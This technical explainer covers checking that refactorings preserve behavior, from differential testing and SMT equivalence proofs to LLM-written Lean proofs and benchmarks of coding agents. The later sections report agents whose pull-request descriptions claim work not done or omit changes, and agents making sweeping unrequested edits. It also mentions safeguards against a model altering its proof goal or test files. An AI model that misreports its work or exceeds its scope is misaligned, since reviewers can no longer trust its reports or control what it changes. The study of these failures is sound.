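If both versions match on all 2,000 inputs tested, a programmer can say with 95% confidence that the mismatch rate is below about 0.15%. Dividing 3 by the number of inputs gives a quick approximation of this limit, so 1,000 inputs without a mismatch give a limit of 0.3%. If a company sends a million invoices a month and the 0.15% limit applies to them, up to 1,500 could be wrong.

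The limit applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tested ones. Suppose the new billing module fails only on orders dated 29 February. A generator that picks dates evenly over a four-year cycle will choose that date once in 1,461 orders on average, so it has about a 25% chance of missing it in 2,000 tries. A generator that uses only dates in 2026 will never find the failure. The 0.15% is also a poor guide to real customers' orders if those orders differ from the generated ones. A company whose customers mostly pay in yen learns almost nothing from 2,000 test orders in euros.

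Coverage-guided fuzzers also break the assumption of independence, because they choose new inputs based on what earlier ones reached. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, show that the chance of finding a particular error then rises during the run. Estimates of the remaining risk that ignore this are much too low, and an engineer may have to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to reach a given level of safety. Atheris, the fuzzer in Dristi and Dwyer's February study, normally works this way, so 0.15% is only a rough guide to their clean runs.

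Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, instead estimate how likely the next input is to reach new code. They divide the number of runs that reached code no other run reached by the total number of runs. In their example, this was 3 of 190 runs, or about 2%. A high estimate is a good reason to keep testing, but a low one is less conclusive for a refactoring, because the two versions can give different results at one particular price, even in a line of code that every order runs.

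### What breaks the comparison

Even two runs of the old version will differ if the program prints the time or random reference numbers. One of the Google engineers reported that comparing a program with an identical copy had shown a "significant regression". Programmers can often remove these differences by giving both versions the same clock reading and the same starting value for their random numbers. Even then, a harmless refactoring will change the output if it makes the program draw random numbers in a different order.

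Outside services cause similar trouble. If the module looks up an exchange rate, the rate may change between the two runs. If it takes payments, running both versions on a real order could charge the customer twice. A common solution is to replace the service with a stand-in that returns recorded replies, but the comparison then covers only the situations in those recordings.

Some of a program's inputs are also easy to forget. McKeeman points out that settings, configuration files and command-line options affect a program's behavior just as its data do. In the first test with generated options, one compiler failed to compile its own files. Two versions of a billing module that match on 2,000 orders with the default settings may still differ for the one branch office that uses another tax setting.

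Finally, the comparison may look at too little of the observable interface. DIFUZZI compares only the values that functions return and the text that programs print. If a refactored billing module returned the right amount but stopped entering it in the company's ledger, the tool would find no mismatch. With `getTokenList`, comparing the returned lists is not enough. The test also has to try adding a word to each list, as a caller might.

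## Proving that two versions are equivalent

A proof of functional equivalence covers every permitted input, including those that no programmer or fuzzer has tried. No tool can determine, for every pair of programs, whether they always give the same results. Such a tool could also solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

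For any program P, we can write two others. One runs P, discards its output and then prints "done". The other only prints "done". If P stops, both print the same thing, but if P runs forever, the first never prints anything. A tool that could check whether any two programs are equivalent could therefore also check whether P stops.

Turing's result rules out a method that works for every pair of programs, but a tool can still prove or disprove equivalence for many pairs and leave the rest undecided. Refactored code is well suited to such tools because most of the new version usually matches the old. A proof has to cover many inputs at once, because testing each one is rarely practical, even when the number of inputs is finite. A function that takes two 32-bit integers (whole numbers stored as 32 binary digits) has 2^64 possible inputs, and a computer that tested a billion a second would need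 about 585 years.

### Asking a solver for a difference

One common method uses an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that searches for values that meet every mathematical condition in a list. The faulty `apply_discount` function, which lost the members' €10 discount, shows how it works.

1. Translate the old version into a formula. The old amount is (price − 10) × 1.20 if `member` is true, and price × 1.20 if it is false.
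2. Translate the new version in the same way. The new amount is price × 1.20, whether or not the customer is a member.
3. State which inputs are permitted, for example that the price is at least 10.
4. Ask the solver for a permitted price and a value of `member` that make the two amounts different.

The solver might return a price of 110 with `member` true, which gives €120 in the old version and €132 in the new one. This is a counterexample, and the programmer can confirm it by running both versions. Once the programmer has repaired the function, the solver reports that no values meet the conditions. Any values that made the versions behave differently would have met them, so this result proves that the versions are equivalent. The solver may also run out of time, in which case the programmer still doesn't know whether they are equivalent.

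Many solvers use a technique called bit-blasting to avoid trying inputs one by one. They represent each 32-bit number as 32 true-or-false values and each calculation as a logic circuit, like those in a computer chip. If a few of these values lead to a contradiction, the solver can discard every input that contains them.

The proof covers only the formulas, which are a model of the program. If the formulas represent prices as exact decimals but the code stores them as rounded binary fractions, the proof could miss a one-cent difference. It also does not cover the company's ledger if the formulas leave it out.

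### The midpoint of two numbers

Binary search finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly looking at the middle of the remaining range. If `lo` and `hi` are the first and last positions in the range, a programmer can write the middle as `(lo + hi) / 2` or `lo + (hi − lo) / 2`. These are equal in school arithmetic, but a signed 32-bit integer cannot be larger than 2,147,483,647. They therefore differ when `lo` is 2,000,000,000 and `hi` is 2,100,000,000, because `lo + hi` exceeds that limit.

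| | (lo + hi) / 2 | lo + (hi − lo) / 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First step | 4,100,000,000, which is too large | 100,000,000 |
| Result in Java | −97,483,648 | 2,050,000,000 |
| Result in C | Undefined | 2,050,000,000 |

When a sum is too large, Java subtracts 2^32 from it. Here that leaves −194,967,296, and half of that is still negative, so it can't be a position in a list. Java's own library contained this fault for about nine years before Joshua Bloch, who had written the code, described it publicly in 2006.

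In C, the same overflow is undefined behavior, so the language's rules place no requirement on what the program does next. It might return the same negative number as Java or crash. Compilers therefore assume that the overflow never happens, which lets them produce faster code.

Equality is therefore the wrong test for this edit in C, because the old version has no particular result for the new one to match. Refinement is a one-way test that allows for such cases. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, give the definition for LLVM, a set of components on which many compilers are built. The new code refines the old if these rules hold for every input:

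- If the old code triggers immediate undefined behavior, such as division by zero, the new code may do anything.
- If the old code returns "poison", LLVM's marker for an ill-defined value, the new code may return any value but must not trigger immediate undefined behavior.
- If the old code returns a well-defined value, the new code must return the same value.

In C, the second midpoint formula refines the first as long as 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi. It gives the same answer when the first doesn't overflow, and a correct answer when the first does. Changing the second formula back to the first is not a refinement, because it would replace the well-defined answer 2,050,000,000 with an undefined result.

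Without the precondition 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi, a solver would quickly find a counterexample. If lo is −3 and hi is 0, the first formula gives −1 and the second gives −2, because both languages round integer division toward zero.

In Java, where overflow has a defined result, the same edit changes an answer from −97,483,648 to 2,050,000,000. Under the strict definition, the edit is therefore a bug fix rather than a refactoring, unless the lists are always too short for the sum to overflow. Refinement and equivalence are the same if the old code has no undefined behavior. Otherwise, refinement is a slightly weaker promise than O(after) = O(before), since somebody may depend on how one compiler handled the undefined case.

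### Loops and recursion

The formulas so far contain no loops. The simplest way to handle a loop is to unroll it, which means writing out its body a fixed number of times. If a billing module loops over the lines of an order and the tool writes out ten copies of the body, the solver can check every order of up to ten lines. It will miss a fault that appears only on the eleventh line, and each extra copy makes the formula harder to solve.

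Benny Godlin and Ofer Strichman found a way to avoid this limit when the two versions are similar, which they describe in *Regression Verification* (2009). Their method first rewrites each loop as a recursive function, one that calls itself. It then pairs each function in the old version with its counterpart in the new one. Suppose the two versions add up the first n lines of an order like this:

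old: total(n) = 0 if n = 0, otherwise price(n) + total(n − 1)

new: total(n) = 0 if n = 0, otherwise total(n − 1) + price(n)

The method replaces the inner call to `total` in both versions with the same unknown function U. The only assumption about U is that equal inputs give equal outputs. The solver then only has to check that price(n) + U(n − 1) equals U(n − 1) + price(n), which involves no loop. Mathematical induction justifies the replacement. The versions agree on an order with no lines, and if they agree on n − 1 lines, they agree on n, so they agree on orders of any length.

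The result covers only inputs on which both versions finish. If the new version also called `total(n)` and ignored the answer, it would run forever, yet it would pass the check because the ignored call doesn't affect the formula. Showing that a version finishes requires a separate proof. The method can also fail on two equivalent versions. If one adds the lines from first to last and the other from last to first, their inner calls have different inputs, so the solver cannot match them.

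### Checking a compiler's work

Compilers constantly rewrite code to make it faster, and each rewrite, like a refactoring, is meant to preserve the program's behavior. One way to guarantee this is to prove the whole compiler correct in advance. The makers of CompCert, a C compiler, did this, but their proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), a post from the developers of Dafny, a language for verified programs. The other way is translation validation, in which a tool checks each rewrite the compiler produces rather than the compiler itself.

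Alive2, the leading tool of this kind for LLVM, uses a solver to look for an input on which the new code fails to refine the old. LLVM's developers routinely use it to vet proposed rewrites. However, it unrolls loops, and it can check a rewrite only for numbers of a fixed size, such as 32 bits. It also handles some arithmetic poorly. One rewrite relies on the fact that dividing x by y, rounding down and multiplying by y never gives more than x. Alive2 had not confirmed this for 32-bit numbers after two hours.

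Liao and colleagues built Trivet, a system from September 2026 that uses a language model to write the proofs instead. The proofs are in Lean, a language whose small core program, the kernel, checks every step. Trivet first writes the theorem that the new code refines the old and divides it into cases according to where undefined behavior can occur. It handles the routine cases itself, such as those where the old code has immediate undefined behavior and there is nothing to prove. It leaves gaps in the difficult cases for the language model, GPT-5.5, to fill. If Lean rejects an attempt, the model receives the error messages and tries again. At the same time, the model proposes up to five counterexamples, which Lean also checks.

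In one example, a single division replaces a loop that, like Hoare's program, divides by repeated subtraction. The model has to find an invariant, and it uses the fact that the number of subtractions done plus the number remaining always equals the quotient. When dividing 17 by 5, this sum is 0 + 3, then 1 + 2, 2 + 1 and 3 + 0. The proof therefore holds however many times the loop runs.

Liao and colleagues tried 148 rewrites, half valid and half invalid, allowing up to two hours for each. In the table, "any size" means that one proof must cover numbers of every permitted size.

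| Type of rewrite | Number | Settled by Trivet | Settled by Alive2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, no loop, fixed size | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Valid, no loop, any size | 30 | 30 | Not supported |
| Valid, with a loop | 14 | 14 | Not tried |
| Invalid, no loop, fixed size | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| Invalid, no loop, any size | 30 | 30 | Not supported |
| Invalid, with a loop | 14 | 13 | Not tried |

Trivet settled 147 of the 148 rewrites, but the selection partly favoured it over Alive2. Half of the fixed-size rewrites without loops were included because Alive2 could not settle them within its usual ten seconds. On the 15 easy valid ones, Alive2 took less than a second each, whereas Trivet typically took almost eight minutes, so it makes sense to try Alive2 first. The rewrites were also short pieces of integer arithmetic, and Trivet cannot yet handle memory or numbers with fractions, which most business software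 needs.

Trivet failed to settle only one rewrite, which replaces a loop that adds x to a running total n times with code that multiplies x by n. If n is 0, the loop never uses x and returns 0. The multiplication always uses x, so it returns poison if x is poison. The model didn't find this counterexample in its five attempts.

When GPT-5.5 had to write the entire proof without Trivet's preparation, it succeeded on 47 of the 60 valid loop-free rewrites. On those 47, the average cost was $13.23 per proof, compared with $1.47 when Trivet prepared the proof.

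Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model "hallucinates" when writing a proof, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and make the model try again. This works only if the model cannot change what it has to prove, so Trivet also checks that the theorem and both versions of the code are unchanged, and that no step of the proof is a placeholder.

### Cheaper proofs and what they cover

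Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check software, has usually taken experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Starting from existing fuzz tests, Claude proved that the tested programs would exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check written into the code).

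Anthropic's work on formally verifying existing software with AI produced about 180 million lines of proofs, according to OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. That is too much to write by hand, but people don't have to read it because the proof checker Rocq checks it. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

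These results are good evidence that AI has made large proofs practical, but the proofs show only that a program never crashes, not that two versions of it are equivalent. A billing module that charged every customer €0 could pass the same check. And if the old module crashes on some orders, a strict refactoring crashes on them too, so it would fail the check despite preserving the module's behaviour.

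Other parts of the project come closer to equivalence. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, meets the format's published specification. Meeting the same specification makes two programs equivalent only if the specification fully determines their output. A compression format usually doesn't, since two compressors can follow it and still produce different files from the same data.

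Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it matched a formal description of how Python behaves. More than 1.7 million randomly generated programs then ran on both this interpreter and the standard one. The results matched for 99.95% of the programs, and the differences in the other 850 or so were known edge cases. Differential testing like this is useful even after a proof because it can expose gaps between the formal description and the real system.

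Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the program. A promise to preserve behavior avoids some of this difficulty. For example, in Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, a tool that checks translations from Rocq into Lean derives the theorem to prove from the original source code. Someone still has to specify the permitted inputs, and the model of the language has to be accurate.

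Faults can also occur in software outside the model. Ten AI agents built and proved a zlib program called lean-zip. *who watches the watchers*, by kirancodes, reports a buffer overflow, a serious memory error, in the runtime that Lean programs need, which the proof did not cover. Anthropic's proofs similarly assume a simplified model of Linux and the processor, with only one thread at a time.

### When refactoring breaks a proof

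If a team proves its billing module correct and then refactors it, the old proof may no longer work, even if every invoice stays the same. Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, measured how often this happens. They automatically applied five kinds of refactoring to 185 small Lean programs and kept 458 new versions that Lean could prove equivalent to the originals. They then checked whether proofs about the originals still worked on the new versions without edits. Some of these proofs came with the programs, and three AI models trained to write proofs produced the others.

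| Refactoring | Supplied proofs that survived | AI-written proofs that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Give the result a temporary name before returning it | 100% | 100% |
| Reverse an `if` condition and swap its branches | 67% | 88–100% |
| Swap two operands, such as a + b for b + a | 18% | 55–61% |
| Move one branch of an `if` into a new function | 18% | 20–25% |
| Move the whole body into a new function | 2% | 10–25% |
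| All | 48% | 59–65% |

The last two refactorings are forms of Extract Method, one of the most common edits programmers make, and they broke most of the proofs. Nearly all the supplied proofs begin by replacing the function's name with its definition. After the edit, the definition contains only a call to the new function, so the code that the next step of the proof applies to is no longer there.

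Most of these breaks were easy to repair. Changing a single name fixed 51 of the 54 supplied proofs to which Mandiga and Li could apply that repair, and 58 of 85 AI-written ones. The AI-written proofs may have survived more often partly because the models could prove only some of the programs. But on the 21 to 25 programs with both kinds of proof, the survival rate of the AI-written ones was still 16 to 20 percentage points higher. These were short programs without recursion, so the figures are weak evidence about large systems.

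A team can also avoid the repair by proving in Lean that the old version is correct and that the new version equals it on every input. Together, these proofs imply that the new version is correct. Mandiga and Li left the proof of equivalence out of their test to see whether the original proof would still work without it. Their automatic search for equivalence proofs succeeded on 178 of the 179 versions that moved the whole function body into a new function. It succeeded on only 50 of the 122 versions with swapped operands, and nearly all the failures involved recursion, where the proof often needs induction.

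### Refactoring tools and their bugs

Refactoring tools in programming editors are meant to make such proofs unnecessary. Each tool checks a list of preconditions and then applies a fixed rule, as Opdyke proposed. If the rule is sound and the tool implements it correctly, every edit preserves behavior. But toolmakers rarely prove either condition, and the tools have bugs.

*Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* collects 226 bug reports from three widely used Java editors (73 from Eclipse, 89 from NetBeans and 64 from IntelliJ IDEA). In 185 of them, the refactored program no longer compiled. In the other 41, it compiled but behaved differently, which is more dangerous because nothing warns the programmer.

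Such silent errors may be more common than bug reports suggest. *Bugs in the Shadows* (2025), a study of refactoring tools for Python, cites researchers who tested 29 Java refactorings on automatically generated programs. They found 57 bugs that stopped programs from compiling and 63 that changed their behavior. Silent errors made up more than half of the bugs found in these tests but only 18% of those in the bug reports. The two collections cover different tools and years, but users are also more likely to notice and report a program that won't compile.

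Many of these bugs occur because preconditions are too weak and the tool allows an unsafe edit. Preconditions can also be too strong, which makes the tool refuse a safe edit. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Small Language Models in Detecting Refactoring Bugs* (2025) describes research on both kinds of error. Since a few preconditions are undecidable, no tool can always avoid both.

A free-form edit, in which a programmer or coding agent rewrites the code directly, doesn't follow a tested rule. It can make changes that no tool offers, but each result needs its own check, much as translation validation checks each rewrite by a compiler. An agent that uses the editor's tool for a routine renaming can rely on a tested rule, but it still needs to run the tests because the rule may have a bug. If the agent redesigns a whole billing module, no single rule covers the work, so evidence of equivalence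 has to come from comparing the old and new versions.

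## How often coding agents break the promise when they refactor

A coding agent that rewrites code freely can break the promise of "refactor" with any edit, by changing what the program does. Researchers have estimated how often this happens from benchmarks, which give different AI models the same tasks, and from the pull requests that agents submit to real projects. An agent can also preserve the program's behavior but fail to do the restructuring. Many published rates combine these two kinds of failure, so how each study counts failures matters as much as its results.

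### SWE Atlas Refactoring

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the data company Scale AI that includes 70 refactoring tasks. Professional software engineers wrote the tasks for large open-source programs. In 29 of them, the agent has to break up long functions or separate jobs that one piece of code had combined. In 20, it changes an interface and everything that calls it. In the rest, it pulls out duplicated code or moves code to a better place.

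One task comes from SimpleLogin, an open-source email service. The code that deletes a customer's web domain sits inside the code for a settings page, and the agent has to move it into a function of its own without changing what it does. Scale AI's *SWE Atlas* page explains how the scoring works:

1. A script runs the project's tests on the agent's version. The agent fails if a test that used to pass now fails, or if it fails a hidden test of the new structure. It also fails if it has edited any test file.
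2. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, compares the agent's edit with a checklist that experts wrote for the task. For SimpleLogin, the checklist asks whether the new function exists, whether the settings page calls it, and whether four lines that load code no longer needed there are gone. The agent has to pass every mandatory item.

If the tests were the only check, every model would have passed 60% to 80% of tasks. But weaker models passed all the mandatory checklist items on less than 35% of tasks, and the strongest did so on up to 55%. According to Scale AI, agents often copy code into a new shared module but leave the original in place. The program still works, but a programmer who later corrects a tax rate in that code has to find both copies.

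The two steps don't correspond exactly to the preservation and change conditions. In one task, the agent had to replace a two-step procedure in k6, a testing tool, with a single method that would run a piece of code once and return the saved result on later calls. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the method but left the old procedure in place, and its method ran the code again on every call. Rerunning the code made a hidden test fail in all three attempts. But the test checked a method that the old program did not have, so the failure showed that the requested change was incomplete, not that existing behavior had broken.

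A few items on the checklist concern preserved behavior. An agent fails one of them if it deletes a feature it was supposed to move, though Scale AI reports that models rarely make such mistakes. The 20% to 40% of attempts that failed the tests are only a rough guide to broken behavior, because some of those failures concern new code and the tests, which average 18 per task, probably miss some real changes in behavior.

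In June 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 led the leaderboard, completing 54.8% of the tasks when run in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 48.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 44.8%. Each figure has a margin of error of almost seven percentage points, so the order of the leaders is uncertain. The improvement over time is clearer. Anthropic's Opus models rose from under 20% to 45% on a sample of 30 tasks between August 2025 and April 2026, with higher scores on both the tests and the checklist. Models newer than Fable 5 have probably done better.

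An agent's results also vary from one attempt to the next, which an average doesn't show. Across all of SWE Atlas, which also covers writing tests and answering questions about code, the two best agents succeeded on about 42% to 43% of attempts, but they succeeded in all three attempts on only 29% of tasks.

### CodeTaste and SWE-Bench ProMax

*CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) scores the two conditions separately. It uses 100 large refactorings that people made in 87 open-source projects, and tests whether agents can make the same changes from a detailed description. The human versions changed 92 files and about 2,600 lines on average.

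To judge whether an agent preserved behavior, Thillen and colleagues ran the project's tests five times on the original program and five times on the human version. The agent's version had to pass at least as many tests as the run with the fewest passes, and fail no more than the run with the most failures. The repeated runs allow for tests that sometimes fail even when the code hasn't changed.

To judge whether the agent had made the change, they used automatic rules that search the code for patterns, about 93 per task. Some rules look for new code that should be there, and others for old code that should be gone. The original program satisfies none of them, so an agent that does nothing scores zero. The combined score, which they call alignment, is

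A = P × I

where P is 1 if the agent's version passes the test requirement and 0 if it does not, and I is the share of the rules it satisfies. The table gives averages over the 100 tasks for three of the four models.

| Model | Met the test requirement (P) | Rules satisfied (I) | Combined (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 76.0% | 89.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 47.0% | 72.2% | 34.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% | 69.2% | 32.4% |

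These models, all from late 2025, did most of the restructuring but failed the test requirement on 24% to 57% of CodeTaste tasks. On SWE Atlas, the checklist was the bigger obstacle. One reason for the difference is that CodeTaste gives partial credit for the change. An agent that satisfies 89% of the rules scores 0.89, whereas an agent that misses one mandatory item on SWE Atlas fails. The refactorings in CodeTaste are also very large, which gives an agent more chances to break something.

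How an agent edits also seems to matter. Thillen and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 made individual, targeted edits, while Sonnet 4.5 often replaced text throughout the project without regard to context. A replacement like that might rename the billing module's `total` but also change the word in places where it meant something else. GPT-5.2 preserved behavior more often than Sonnet 4.5, even though it ran the tests less often.

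The test requirement also has weaknesses. It compares how many tests pass, so an edit that breaks one test and repairs another can still meet it. Some failures may also come from unfinished work. If an agent renames a function but updates only half the callers, the change is incomplete and the program crashes, so it fails both conditions. Each agent had a budget of $11 per task, and GPT-5.2 reached that limit on 14 tasks, where its unfinished code still counted.

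In a second version of the test, the agents received only a short hint, averaging 38 characters, about which part of the program needed work. The best combined score fell to 7.7%. An agent that carried out a safe but different refactoring would also score close to zero, so this result doesn't mean that agents broke the promise 92% of the time. When GPT-5.2 wrote a plan before editing, its score rose to 14.1%, and it met the test requirement no less often. Some other models met that requirement less often after planning, because their plans led them to attempt changes two or three times as large.

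*SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 170 refactorings from real projects in seven programming languages. Experts rewrote each description to state what should change and what should stay the same, and removed tests that correct solutions could fail. The benchmark has only one score, and an agent succeeds on a refactoring only if its version passes every remaining test.

The best result was 41.2%, from GPT-5.2 working through OpenHands, an open-source program that lets a model edit files and run commands. GPT-5.2 scored only 21.8% with a simpler program of the same kind, so the score depends heavily on the software around the model.

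Most of the failures seem to be unfinished changes. Shi and colleagues compared how many files two of the models edited with how many the human programmers had edited. About 20 files or fewer were enough for 90% of the human refactorings, while 90% of the agents' attempts stopped at about 10. The agents often found the central files and then failed to update the code that depended on them. The file counts are indirect evidence, since a smaller edit can be a better one, but they agree with what Scale AI found. GPT-5.2's 58.8% failure rate therefore doesn't measure how often it broke existing behavior.

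An agent can also keep its failure rate down by attempting very little. *From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent given the general instruction to "improve maintainability" mostly made safe, superficial edits. Renaming variables made up 41% to 57% of its refactorings, and fewer than half of its runs improved the code by the researchers' measure. When a tool pointed it to specific problems, it used Extract Method much more, but structural changes like this were more likely to break the program.

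### Breaking changes in real projects

Benchmarks use tasks that researchers chose, so they may not reflect what agents do in everyday work. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) searched 4,798 pull requests by agents and 1,026 by people, all to Python projects on GitHub, for breaking changes. These are edits that could stop other code from working with the program, such as removing a function or changing the inputs it needs. The table shows how many of the edited files contained at least one breaking change.

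| Type of work | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| New feature | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fix | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Faster performance | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Routine chores | 9.35% | 4.95% |
| All | 3.45% | 7.40% |

Ferdous and colleagues conclude that agents are safer than humans at building new things but riskier at maintaining existing code. If they are right, refactoring is among the tasks where agents need the closest supervision.

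The tool behind these figures compares the functions and classes in each file before and after the edit, without running the code, and looks for 17 patterns that can break compatibility. The researchers checked 94 of the flagged changes and agreed with about 95% of them. This check shows that the tool is good at recognizing the patterns, but not that any program stopped working, because the tool counts a change even if nobody uses the function.

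In the billing module, the tool would flag the renaming of `total` to `amount_due` even if the programmer updated every caller, because a public function has disappeared. It would miss the faulty `apply_discount`, which overcharges members, because `amount_due` still has the same name and takes the same input. A flag is most useful when outsiders call the code, and here it would have warned the programmer about the accountant's script.

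Refactoring normally involves renaming and moving functions, whereas a new feature mostly adds code. Even a careful programmer would therefore get more flags for refactoring than for features. This could explain the gap between 6.72% and 2.89% even if agents break behavior equally often in both kinds of work.

It doesn't account for the human figures, which go the other way, but those figures may rest on little refactoring. For the overall human rate to be as high as 7.40%, at least 86% of the edited files must come from feature work, and at most about 10% from refactoring. The human pull requests were also much larger, averaging 36 edited files each compared with the agents' five, counting a file again each time a new commit edits it. A few big pull requests could therefore have a large effect on the 4.36%, and Ferdous and colleagues don't report how many there were.

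Counting files also makes a group that works on widely used functions look safer, even if its members make the same kind of edit as other groups. Suppose a programmer renames a function that only one other file uses. The edit touches two files and one contains a breaking change, so the rate is 50%. If 20 other files use the function, the same renaming gives a rate of 1 in 21, or about 5%.

The difference between 6.72% and 4.36% is weak evidence that agents are worse than people at preserving behavior. But it does suggest that agents' refactorings change a public interface often enough for a reviewer to ask who else might be using it.

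### Whether the label fits the change

A reviewer can hold an agent to the promise of "refactor" only if the agent says that it is refactoring. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Refactoring*, studied 14,998 commits that agents had made to 1,613 Java projects. They used RefactoringMiner, a program that compares two versions of Java code and identifies the refactorings between them, and found 51,412. Of these, 18,801, or 36.6%, were in commits whose messages did not state an intention to refactor. (Some other papers cite a figure of over 53% from an earlier version of the study.)

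The unannounced refactoring was often extensive. Judging from the published totals, about 1,900 of the commits whose messages didn't state an intention to refactor contained refactoring, with an average of 10 refactorings each, compared with about eight in the 3,907 commits whose messages did. A few very large commits may have raised either average, but the unannounced refactoring clearly went beyond renaming an occasional variable.

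The real share of unannounced refactoring is probably higher than 36.6%. Horikawa and colleagues classified commit messages with a standard list of 87 words and phrases, which includes "refactor" and "rename" but also "add", "fix", "change" and "create". A message such as "Add currency field" therefore counts as stating an intention to refactor if the commit contains a refactoring. However, an agent might leave refactoring out of a commit message and mention it in the pull request description, which is what many reviewers read.

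The study also found no sign that agents rename more functions than people do, which might have explained the breaking changes. Renaming a method made up 4.3% of the agents' refactorings and 4.4% of those in an earlier study of human programmers. These figures come from Java projects, so the comparison with Python is loose. Almost 90% of the commits came from one agent, OpenAI's Codex, so the results are weak evidence about other agents.

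Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared the descriptions of 23,247 pull requests with the code in them. They gave each one a similarity score between 0 and 1:

s = 0.3a + 0.4b + 0.3c

Here *a* measures whether the description is long enough for the size of the change, *b* whether the kinds of file it mentions (such as tests) really changed, and *c* whether its wording fits the type of task. A score below 0.61 counted as a serious mismatch. Of the 1,553 refactoring pull requests, 54 (3.5%) had a serious mismatch, compared with 1.7% of all pull requests.

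The score is fairly crude. When two of the researchers read 600 pull requests themselves, they agreed with about three quarters of the serious mismatches the score had flagged, but it had missed almost half of the ones they found. It may also be biased against refactoring. "Rename `total` to `amount_due` everywhere" completely describes a change to 200 files, but a short description of a large change lowers a. This could explain some of the gap between 3.5% and 1.7%.

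The researchers themselves read 432 pull requests whose descriptions fully or partly failed to match the code changes, and sorted them by type of mismatch. The most common fault overall was describing changes that the agent had not made (45.4% of cases). Among refactorings, it was leaving out significant changes that the agent had made (40.5%).

In a refactoring, a change the agent doesn't report is more worrying than a report of work it hasn't done. A reviewer can search for a function the agent claims to have added and find that it isn't there. But when the agent rewrites the tax calculation and its description mentions only a new name, the reviewer has no particular reason to look at the tax. Maintainers accepted about 43% of the refactorings with a serious mismatch between description and code, compared with 78% of the others.

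### Refactoring that nobody asked for

Agents also refactor when they have been asked to do something else, which produces tangled changes. *Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to remove three lines of unused code and changed 16,881 lines in 89 files. Another agent, asked to lengthen a time limit in a test, added so much extra code that a developer told it to "limit the changes to absolute minimum".

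Tian and colleagues found that agents mixed refactoring into other changes less often than people did. They used 128 bug reports and feature requests for Java programs, none of which was primarily a request for refactoring. For each, they compared the human programmers' solution with up to 36 AI attempts, from 12 models working through three agent programs. After discarding empty or unusable attempts, they had 3,691.

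| | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions with some refactoring | 21.43% (791 of 3,691) | 36.72% (47 of 128) |
| Average refactorings per solution | 0.66 | 1.75 |
| Most common type | Extract Variable | Extract Method |

Extract Variable gives a name to part of a calculation, so it usually affects only a line or two. People more often reorganized whole functions. This comparison is better than most because the people and the agents worked on the same tasks. However, the projects had accepted all of the human solutions, while many of the agents' attempts failed. An agent that makes little progress on a problem also has less opportunity to refactor the surrounding code.

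The 12 models are now old, dating from 2024 or the first half of 2025. They include GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Refactoring appeared in 11% of one model's attempts and 29% of another's, so newer models could easily fall outside that range. The rate also varied by agent program, from 15% with OpenHands to 26% with SWE-agent.

Tian and colleagues also found that attempts containing extra refactoring were less likely to compile, even after allowing for the size of the edit, the difficulty of the task and the model. They found no clear link between the extra refactoring and whether an attempt solved the problem. These are correlations, but an experiment gave them some support. When another AI system removed or repaired refactorings that looked unnecessary or unsafe, the share of attempts that compiled rose from 19% to 38%. Only 2.8% of the previously unsuccessful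 attempts then passed all the tests, so most of them had other faults too.

A refactoring mistake is harder to notice than a compile error when a reviewer can't tell it apart from the effects of a bug fix. On this evidence, people create that risk more often than these older agents did.

### What the rates can be compared on

The table sets out what each study counted.

| Study | Unit | What the rate measures | AI systems | Human comparison |
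|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE Atlas Refactoring | Attempts at 70 tasks | Passing the tests and all mandatory checklist items | Up to June 2026 | No |
| CodeTaste | Attempts at 100 tasks | Meeting the test requirement, and share of rules satisfied | Late 2025 | No |
| SWE-Bench ProMax | Attempts at 170 tasks | Passing every test | Late 2025 and early 2026 | No |
| Ferdous and colleagues | Edited files | Changes to a public interface | Mostly 2025 | Yes |
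| Horikawa and colleagues | Individual refactorings | Commit messages that don't state the intention | Mostly 2025 | Not for this rate |
| Gong and colleagues | Pull requests | Descriptions that don't match the code | Mostly 2025 | No |
| Tian and colleagues | Solutions to 128 problems | Refactoring mixed into other work | 2024 to mid-2025 | Yes |

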